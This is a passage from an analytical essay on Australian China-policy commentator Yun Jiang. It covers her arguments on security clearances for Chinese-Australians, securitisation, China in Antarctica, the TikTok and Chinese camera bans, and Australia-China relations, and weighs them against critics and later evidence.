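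She accepted that some technologies needed protection but complained that nobody knew which ones, because almost any new technology could have a military use. Chinese-Australian academics told her they were wary of applying for grants in case their birthplace or past collaborations counted against them. She didn't say how many she had interviewed. She proposed that the government publish clear guidance on how it assesses security in grant applications and which partnerships are unacceptable.

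### Do family ties justify extra scrutiny?

In her 2023 essay *Usual Suspects*, Jiang used her own background to argue that ties to the Chinese Communist Party prove very little. She belonged to its children's organisation, half her family are party members, and her grandfather was a senior army officer. About one in 15 people in China is a member, so most migrants from the mainland probably have a relative who is. Screening for party ties would flag nearly all of them, so it would not help identify the few who work for Beijing.

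This is a good argument against treating ties as evidence of disloyalty, but whoever grants a security clearance also has to consider the risk of coercion. An entirely loyal official with parents in China can still be threatened through them, a risk most of her colleagues don't face. Jiang herself has written about how the Chinese government puts pressure on dissidents through their relatives, and she said her appearance at the Senate hearing might have endangered her family.

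She doesn't ask for the checks to be dropped, and the 2021 brief calls careful screening "imperative" for anyone who will handle classified material. The dispute over clearances is about how much weight family ties should carry, how long the checks should take and what happens afterwards. Having relatives in China, unlike heritage alone, is a fair reason to ask someone more questions before giving them access to secrets. Neither was a reason to question witnesses at a public hearing that gave them no such access.

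The dispute resurfaced in August 2026, when *The Australian* questioned the access of Charles Qin, a Mandarin interpreter for prime ministers from both main parties. It cited his past visiting posts at Chinese universities, his role in community organisations and his support for trade with China. Collinson (2026) accepted that some of these ties deserved scrutiny, but argued that a series of innocent associations can together make someone look guilty without any evidence of misconduct. She noted that the people who know China best will usually have ties there. In her institute's polls, about four in ten Australians have consistently agreed that Beijing could mobilise Australians of Chinese origin against Australia's interests.

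The government could help by publishing clearance refusal rates and waiting times by country of birth, and separately for applicants with and without close relatives in China. If Chinese-Australians with no such relatives also waited longer, exposure to coercion could not be the whole explanation for the delays. Departments could also report how many cleared Chinese speakers work on China.

There is more evidence on promotion, though it isn't specific to Chinese-Australians. *Modelling Australian Public Service Careers* (Breunig, Hansell and Win, 2023) found that staff from non-English-speaking backgrounds had much lower promotion prospects at higher ranks, even though they were less likely to leave. Language proficiency and cultural assimilation explained only part of the difference, and the rest could reflect a penalty for not being white.

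The Australian Public Service Commission's *Australian Public Service Culturally and Linguistically Diverse (CALD) Employment Strategy Consultation Paper* (2023), however, reports that staff born in North-East Asia, a region that includes China, had the highest average promotion rate of any group between 2004 and 2022, including the Australian-born. The two findings can both be true if these staff rise quickly through the junior ranks and then stall.

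### Staffing since the brief

In July 2023 Jiang discussed careers in national security on The National Security Podcast's *Risk and reward* (2023) with Jennifer Hsu, who wrote a Lowy Institute study of opinion in Chinese communities. The programme's notes included a call for listeners to send their experiences to the team preparing a diversity strategy for the public service.

That strategy set a benchmark of 24 per cent for senior executives whose first language is not exclusively English. The Canberra Times reported interim targets of 13 per cent by the end of 2026, 15 per cent by 2028 and 17 per cent by 2030. The share was about 11 per cent in June 2023 and only 11.8 per cent in June 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Senior Executive Service cultural and linguistic diversity*. Among all APS staff, it was 26.8 per cent.

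In the departments that matter most for China policy, the 2025 figure for senior executives was 18.5 per cent in Foreign Affairs and Trade, 12 per cent in PM&C, 9 per cent in Defence and 8.3 per cent in Treasury. Treasury's figure is striking because close to a third of staff in its portfolio did not have English as their only first language in 2023.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Diversity in the APS workforce* describes reforms for these staff that are mainly leadership guidance, coaching and training. None of them concerns security clearances. The new figures also group together all languages other than English, so they don't show whether the service still has only two Chinese-Australian first assistant secretaries.

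## The case against treating every China question as a security threat

Jiang spent most of 2022 and 2023 as the first AIIA China Matters Fellow. The Australian Institute of International Affairs (AIIA), the country's oldest private foreign policy research institute, created the two-year post with China Matters, a small policy institute, to support younger China specialists. The fellow's reports had to cover developments in China that mattered to Australia. According to China Matters, only Australian citizens and wholly Australian-owned companies or foundations could fund the post, presumably to prevent accusations that the fellow was taking foreign money.

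China Matters had reason to be careful. Its founder, Linda Jakobson, recalled in a farewell letter (China Matters, 2024) that people in government had wanted to "muzzle" the institute in 2020.

Jiang had started her AIIA fellowship by March 2022, and the institute still introduced her as the fellow at a talk on 28 November 2023, described in AIIA's *After Stabilisation* (2023). She wrote four reports, on China's activities in Antarctica, its efforts to attract scientists, its relations with Indonesia and its future relations with Australia. Much of this work, and many of her shorter articles, warned against securitisation.

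### What securitisation means

Securitising an issue means treating it as a matter of national security rather than ordinary policy. In the best-known account, developed by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, a politician, official or journalist presents something as a threat to survival. If the audience accepts this, the government can justify measures that would otherwise face much more argument.

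The audience's existing fears matter too. An analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) applied the theory to Australian media reports of a coordinated Chinese campaign of subversion. It linked the public response to old fears of communist infiltration and of being "swamped" by Asian migrants. Later research from UTS (2026) described a "coalition of securitisation" made up of media, politicians and the security establishment.

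Jiang uses the term more loosely and applies it to both countries. She argues that both governments have become more willing to give up economic gains and more inclined to see anything uncertain as a threat. As more subjects become security matters, trade and investment suffer, and people with ties to both countries come under suspicion.

The word "securitisation" tends to suggest that a threat is exaggerated, but governments can securitise real threats too. Jiang's argument therefore depends on the particular case.

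### Antarctica

When Prime Minister Scott Morrison updated Australia's Antarctic strategy in early 2022, he said of China that "they don't share the same objectives as Australia". In *China's Antarctic ambitions*, published that August, Jiang argued that popular fears about China's objectives there were overstated and came from a mistaken belief that China would do in Antarctica what it had done in the South China Sea.

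The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans new territorial claims and military activity. Seven countries, including Australia, already had claims. China joined in the 1980s and has no claim, but it has the same rights to do research on the continent.

A claim would therefore gain China very little. China would have to leave the treaty to make one and would then struggle to defend it. Jiang thought China was better off rejecting everyone else's claims, as the United States and most other countries do.

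Jiang's argument about militarisation responded to people such as Anne-Marie Brady, a New Zealand specialist on China. Brady had written about China's "undeclared military activities" in Antarctica, citing soldiers who help with building and transport, and equipment that also has military uses. Jiang replied that the Antarctic Treaty allows this, and that Australia, New Zealand and the United States regularly use military staff and equipment for logistics. But this doesn't fully answer Brady, because the treaty also requires countries to declare the military personnel and equipment they send.

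The Madrid Protocol, a 1991 agreement that countries can ask to review from 2048, bans mining in Antarctica. Lifting the ban would require ratification by three-quarters of the countries with a vote on Antarctic matters, including all 26 that had one in 1991. Australia is one of the 26, so it could block the change alone.

China could still defy the mining ban. Jiang thought the damage to its reputation would outweigh the benefit, partly because a shrinking population would need fewer minerals. The population argument is weak, since demand for a particular mineral can rise while a population falls. She also quoted a Chinese official who said the country "must make strategic preparations" in case negotiations on mining reopened.

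Jiang acknowledged that China could be a difficult partner. It had become the only country opposing new marine protected areas in recent negotiations, and it once fought a proposal after raising no concerns while others were drafting it. She thought China was trying to bend the system without breaking it.

She recommended inviting Chinese icebreakers back to Hobart. In 2020 one of them had called at Christchurch instead, apparently as a snub. She also wanted more joint research on climate. In 2020 Australia had decided not to renew funding for a joint ocean research centre because the centre's work might help China detect submarines by satellite. The head of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, answered that all the centre's results were public. Jiang objected that the government had shut the whole centre rather than the one programme that worried it.

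The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank in Canberra, is much more pessimistic. In The Strategist's *Ice panda* (2024), it argues that China can undermine the treaty without breaking it. Chinese industrial policy deliberately merges civilian and military work, so research access may serve military purposes even if no soldier does anything forbidden. ASPI wanted Australia to invest in its bases and its ability to monitor China's activity, and to review joint research that might have helped China.

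The point about civilian and military work is serious. Jiang showed that China's activities resembled other countries', but two countries can run identical satellite stations and plan to use them differently in a war. However, *Ice panda* gives no example of China using its access for military purposes. It also says that China is in Antarctica only because Australia and other claimants cooperate, which is hard to reconcile with the access the Antarctic Treaty gives its members.

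China opened its fifth Antarctic station in February 2024. That August, two years after Jiang's report, ASPI still accepted that China was not overtly in breach of the treaty. This fits her forecast so far, but its hardest test, on mining, cannot come before 2048.

### TikTok and security cameras

By February 2023 federal departments had banned staff from installing TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, on work devices. They had also promised to remove security cameras made by the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua. In AIIA's *Australia Needs to Think Beyond China About Data Security*, Jiang called this a "whack-a-mole approach".

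Jiang agreed with banning TikTok from work devices because it collects sensitive data. But Facebook and Twitter also collect a great deal of it, and most such companies sell personal data, so the Chinese government could buy it. In 2018 it emerged that Strava, an American exercise app, could reveal the movements of soldiers at military bases. She suggested that departments allow only apps on an approved list, which would keep out both TikTok and Strava without naming any country.

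She made a similar argument about cameras. A government doesn't have to make a device to spy through it. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, takes data from phones made elsewhere. A badly installed camera is also insecure wherever it was made. Jiang accepted that making the equipment might make spying easier, and she called the country of ownership "an additional risk factor", but she thought the sensitivity of the information should matter more. Intelligence agencies would probably avoid Hikvision, while a Hikvision camera in a museum would record little that a visitor couldn't photograph.

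The case for country-based bans starts with Beijing's power to make demands of Chinese companies. AIIA's *Regulating Chinese-Made CCTV Cameras in Australia* describes how Hikvision and Dahua align themselves with the state, and says they may be legally required to hand over data. Manufacturers can also change the software on a device through an update, which gives them control that buying data from a broker would not.

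Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, had called espionage and foreign interference a greater threat than terrorism. His warning was about spying in general, and it is not evidence that China was using TikTok to spy. Some supporters of action on TikTok still relied on it, and Strategic Analysis Australia's *An Australian decision on TikTok can use the advice we already have* took it as grounds for a decision on the app, which had 8.5 million Australian users.

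A government could also refuse to buy from Hikvision and Dahua on human rights grounds, even if their cameras were perfectly secure. The two companies compete for sales to public security agencies in Xinjiang, where the United Nations found evidence of serious human rights violations, according to The Conversation's *Is China out to spy on us through drones and other tech*. Jiang's article doesn't discuss this argument.

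Bans by country are also easy to enforce, because anyone can read the maker's name on a camera, while checking how it connects to a network takes an expert. For apps, I think Jiang's approved list is clearly better, since it is just as easy to enforce and covers more of the risk. The choice is harder for cameras, because most government offices hold information that is more sensitive than a museum's but less sensitive than an intelligence agency's.

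### A dozen interviews in China

In late August 2023 Jiang visited Shanghai and Beijing, her first trip to China in nine years, and interviewed around a dozen international relations specialists. She used the interviews in *Can Australia and China have a stable relationship?*, which China Matters (2023) published that November, just after Anthony Albanese became the first Australian prime minister to visit China since 2016.

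Most of the scholars were pessimistic about the long term. They thought relations had been fairly stable until about 2017, when Australia started "demonising" China. They usually attributed this to American pressure, and some could not believe that Australia might have sided with the United States for its own reasons.

Others pointed out that Australia had sometimes gone further than the Americans, for example by being the first to ban Huawei from its 5G network. They put this down to fear. Australia is an English-speaking country far from its main allies, and they saw antagonising China as a "shortcut" to ensuring the United States would not abandon it.

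If Australia only follows Washington, punishing it with trade sanctions would seem pointless. Some scholars thought China's decision to do so was partly emotional. China's leaders want recognition as a great power almost equal to the United States and expect some deference from smaller countries, so Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 felt like an insult to them.

Most of the scholars gave little weight to China's own conduct, such as its military build-up in the South China Sea. Some admitted to Jiang that this conduct might have antagonised other countries but were not comfortable publishing that view.

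Jiang disagreed with much of this. She thought the scholars underestimated how much American allies had feared abandonment under Donald Trump. She said China's sense of victimhood and its refusal to believe that Australia could make its own foreign policy were obstacles to better relations. She also noticed that each government saw itself as merely reacting to the other.

A dozen interviews can show what arguments Chinese specialists make, but not how many specialists accept each one. Jiang called her interviews a "snapshot of mainstream thinking" and also cited published Chinese research. The interviews are weaker evidence of why Xi Jinping punished Australia, because the scholars were guessing at his motives. They are most useful for learning opinions that specialists would not publish, though some interviewees may also have held back when speaking to Jiang, a former Australian official.

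Her main claim is that securitisation is the biggest long-term obstacle to a stable relationship. She bases it more on policy than on the interviews. China was spending heavily to become self-sufficient in food and technology, including US$143 billion over five years on semiconductors. It had widened its definition of espionage, and investigators had raided consulting firms that foreign companies relied on for information. In a video on the Beijing subway, even an egg producer described resisting foreign companies that tried to "choke" it.

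Australia had not gone as far. The Albanese government did not treat most domestic issues as security matters, but Jiang thought it still tended to when China was involved. Politicians worried about Chinese-made solar panels and called for "diversification", which in practice meant trading less with China. Chinese investment in Australia had fallen every year from 2016 to 2021.

The evidence on trade is weaker than Jiang's claim suggests. She wrote that total trade was largely unaffected, even by China's sanctions. Investment did fall, and she blamed security scrutiny, but in late 2016 Beijing had also tightened its controls on money leaving China.

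James Laurenceson, director of the Australia-China Relations Institute (UTS:ACRI), was more optimistic when he and Jiang discussed the subject on 9 November. According to UTS:ACRI's transcript, *The PRC’s foreign policy in the post-COVID era* (2023), he thought both governments now had realistic expectations and neither wanted to return to the dysfunction of 2020 to 2022. He also believed Australia was closer to China than to the United States on international economic issues. Jiang replied that the United States considered more and more technologies sensitive and would press its allies to do the same. Trade might therefore steady the relationship less than it once had.

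Her recommendations to the Australian government included these:

- Announce small joint projects with China at about the same time as projects with the United States, for example on scams that target Chinese students.
- Offer incentives for joint research in areas without security concerns, and encourage conferences in third countries so that neither side's security agencies have to vet the visitors.
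- Support a regular private dialogue between prominent people from both countries, like the one Australia has with the United States.
- Endow an independent centre for research on China, so that its work would not depend on each year's budget.

These ideas are modest and sensible, but they would do little about the technology restrictions that worried her most, which Washington and Beijing largely control.

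### How much does a Chinese owner prove?

Jiang and her critics agree that Chinese ownership adds to the risk. They disagree about how far Chinese ownership or presence is itself evidence of danger.

Jiang treats Chinese ownership as a reason to look more closely. She thinks the decision should then depend on what information is exposed, what China would gain, and whether it could get the same thing another way. Her critics think ownership tells them most of what they need to know, because the Chinese state can compel companies and researchers to help it and would do so in secret, so waiting for proof might mean waiting until the damage was done. Their argument is strong for military communications but weak for a museum camera, which staff could replace if something went wrong.

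Events since 2023 have supported Laurenceson's view of trade more than Jiang's. China lifted nearly all its sanctions even though Australia had not changed its defence policy. Even so, UTS (2024) suggested in a November analysis that Australia might have to abandon stabilisation as its ultimate goal.

Her worry about personal ties may have more support. In June 2026, UTS's *Australia-China education and research ties at a crossroads* reported that Chinese nationals' applications for visas to study at Australian universities had fallen by a third that financial year. Security concerns may have contributed, but so might costs, visa policy or China's weaker economy.

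In a poll published on 3 December 2026 and summarised in UTS:ACRI's *Australia-China Weekly Brief* (2026), 70 per cent of Australians supported stronger connections with China, up from about 60 per cent between 2021 and 2024. In the same poll, 71 per cent saw China as a security threat, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Respondents also considered the United States about as willing as China to use economic coercion against Australia. These results suggest that voters can see China as a threat without wanting less to do with it, though they don't show who is right about TikTok.

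### After the fellowship

During the fellowship, Jiang also gave a lecture in Sydney in May 2022, followed by a conversation with the journalist Stan Grant, and returned to the television programme *Q&A* that October. According to the Australia-China Relations Institute, she has also commented for Al Jazeera and trained senior public servants.

Jiang was a visiting fellow at UTS:ACRI by November 2023. The university set up the institute in 2014 to study relations between Australia and China. When China Matters closed, it gave its remaining money to the institute for a new fellowship that sends researchers to China. The 2026–27 fellow, Annie Drahos, is studying research collaboration and securitisation in the iron ore relationship, according to UTS's *2026-27 Fellow*.

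Jiang is now an adjunct fellow at the institute. According to her biography on its website, she is also researching competition policy at Treasury, her first employer, and studying Arabic and Hindi at the ANU. The biography is undated, but the institute updated the page in 2025 or later, since another entry refers to a 2024–25 fellowship as finished.

The Treasury work is quite far from China policy. Win, Hambur and colleagues (2025) thanked a Yun Jiang, very probably the same person, for research assistance on *Tracking mergers and acquisitions using Australian administrative data*. They built the first large database of Australian company mergers, partly by looking for groups of workers who moved together from one firm to another.

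Jiang seems to have published little or nothing on China in 2025 and 2026. If she is a Treasury employee again, the public service's rules on public comment apply to her.
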